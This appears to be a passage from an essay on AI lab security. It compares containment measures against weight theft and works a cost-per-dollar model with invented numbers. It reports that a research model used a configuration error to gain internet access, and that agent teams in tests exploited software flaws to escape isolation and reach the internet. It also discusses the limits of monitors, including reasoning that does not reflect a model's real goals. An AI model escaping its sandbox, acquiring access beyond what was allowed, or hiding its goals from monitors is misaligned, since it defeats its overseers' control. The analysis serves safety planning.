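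On August 7, OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days. Training resumed on October 1 with internet access blocked.

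OpenAI presented most of the resulting measures as ways to contain its models. But many would also hinder thieves, because an escaping agent and an intruder who controls a machine in the cluster both need a way out. OpenAI doesn't sort the measures by their effect on thieves, so the last column below is an inference from how each measure works.

| Measure | Effect on the lab's own models | Effect on thieves |
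|---|---|---|
| Cutting training systems off from the internet | Blocks an agent's route to outside systems | Blocks theft over the same route, but not someone carrying out a disk |
| Running model-written code in stronger isolation | Keeps an agent away from other systems | Also contains an intruder's code, but not an insider with proper access |
| Removing shared services and permanent access rights | Leaves fewer paths for an agent | Makes each stolen account less useful |
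| Encrypting saved copies of the weights | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself | Makes stolen files useless without the key |
| Monitoring models' reasoning and actions | Can catch an agent misbehaving | Helps mainly if the thief works through an agent |
| Alignment training | Makes misbehaviour less likely | Does little against a human thief |
| Pausing training | Stops the immediate danger from that run | Leaves existing weights where they are |

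In OpenAI's own tests before training resumed, teams of its AI agents used unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. A human intruder might have used the same weaknesses, so fixing them probably reduced the risk of weight theft too.

OpenAI said it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. That is less reassuring about human attackers, because the monitors look at a model's internal activity, written reasoning and actions, and a thief with a stolen login may produce none of these. Monitoring is also limited for models, since Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals.

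Monitoring could still limit theft through a hijacked agent. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and expects staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. At 1 MB per second, a thief could take 3.6 GB in that hour, or 0.36% of a 1 TB file.

The expert rankings also suggest that containment is cost-effective. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked a framework for managing the risks of AI agents fourth for cost-effectiveness and the study of attacks by AI systems on their own infrastructure fifth, both ahead of hardware to protect weights. However, one of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents.

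### Comparing two projects

A lab can compare a security project with another safety project by how much expected harm each prevents per dollar:

harm prevented per dollar = fall in probability × harm if it happens ÷ cost

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a lab has $100 million for one project and counts harm to society as well as to itself. A monitoring project would lower the chance of a disaster caused by the lab's own model from 5% to 3%. Such a disaster would cost $60 billion, so monitoring would prevent $1.2 billion of expected harm, or $12 per dollar spent. A security project would instead cut the chance of theft by a quarter.

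Suppose a stolen model causes $5 billion of harm each month until open-weight models catch up. If that takes four months, the theft causes $20 billion of harm. If the chance of theft is 20%, the security project lowers it to 15% and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, or $10 for each dollar spent. Monitoring prevents slightly more harm per dollar.

The next table shows the harm that the security project prevents per dollar when the lag or the chance of theft changes.

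| Chance of theft without the project | 2-month lag | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.50 | $5.00 | $8.75 |
| 20% | $5.00 | $10.00 | $17.50 |
| 40% | $10.00 | $20.00 | $35.00 |

The lab should choose security wherever the figure is above $12. With a 20% chance of theft, the ranking flips at a lag of 4.8 months. Epoch's four-month lag for general ability is below that threshold, and Barry's lag of six to seven months for hacking ability is above it. With a four-month lag, the ranking flips once the chance of theft exceeds 24%, and nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to be sure whether a real lab is above or below 24%.

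The choice also depends on how well the project works. Against a top state operation, the same $100 million might prevent only a tenth of thefts. With a 20% chance of theft and a seven-month lag, it would prevent $7 of harm per dollar, and monitoring would again prevent more.

If AI Lab Watch's argument about a secure lead is right, theft also causes a harm that doesn't depend on the open-weight lag. If that harm cost society another $10 billion by forcing the lab to rush its safety work, the security project would prevent $15 of harm per dollar spent, at a 20% chance of theft and a four-month lag. That would be enough to put security first. People who agree about the lag and the chance of theft can still disagree about priorities if they disagree about how a lab would use its lead.

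A project that improves both security and safety can prevent more harm per dollar than one specialised in either. Suppose isolating the training systems costs $100 million, lowers the chance of theft from 20% to 16% and lowers the chance of a disaster caused by the lab's own model from 5% to 4%. With a four-month lag, each dollar prevents $8 of theft-related harm and $6 of other harm. The total of $14 is higher than either specialised project's, although each specialised project prevents more of the harm it was designed for. If a lab's security and safety teams plan separately, both could therefore reject the isolation project.

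The better project to fund also changes as the lab spends more. With a 20% chance of theft and a seven-month lag, the first security project prevents $17.50 of harm per dollar spent. If each later one also stops a quarter of the remaining thefts, the second prevents about $13 per dollar and the third less than $10. The lab should therefore fund two security projects, then the monitoring project, then a third security project.
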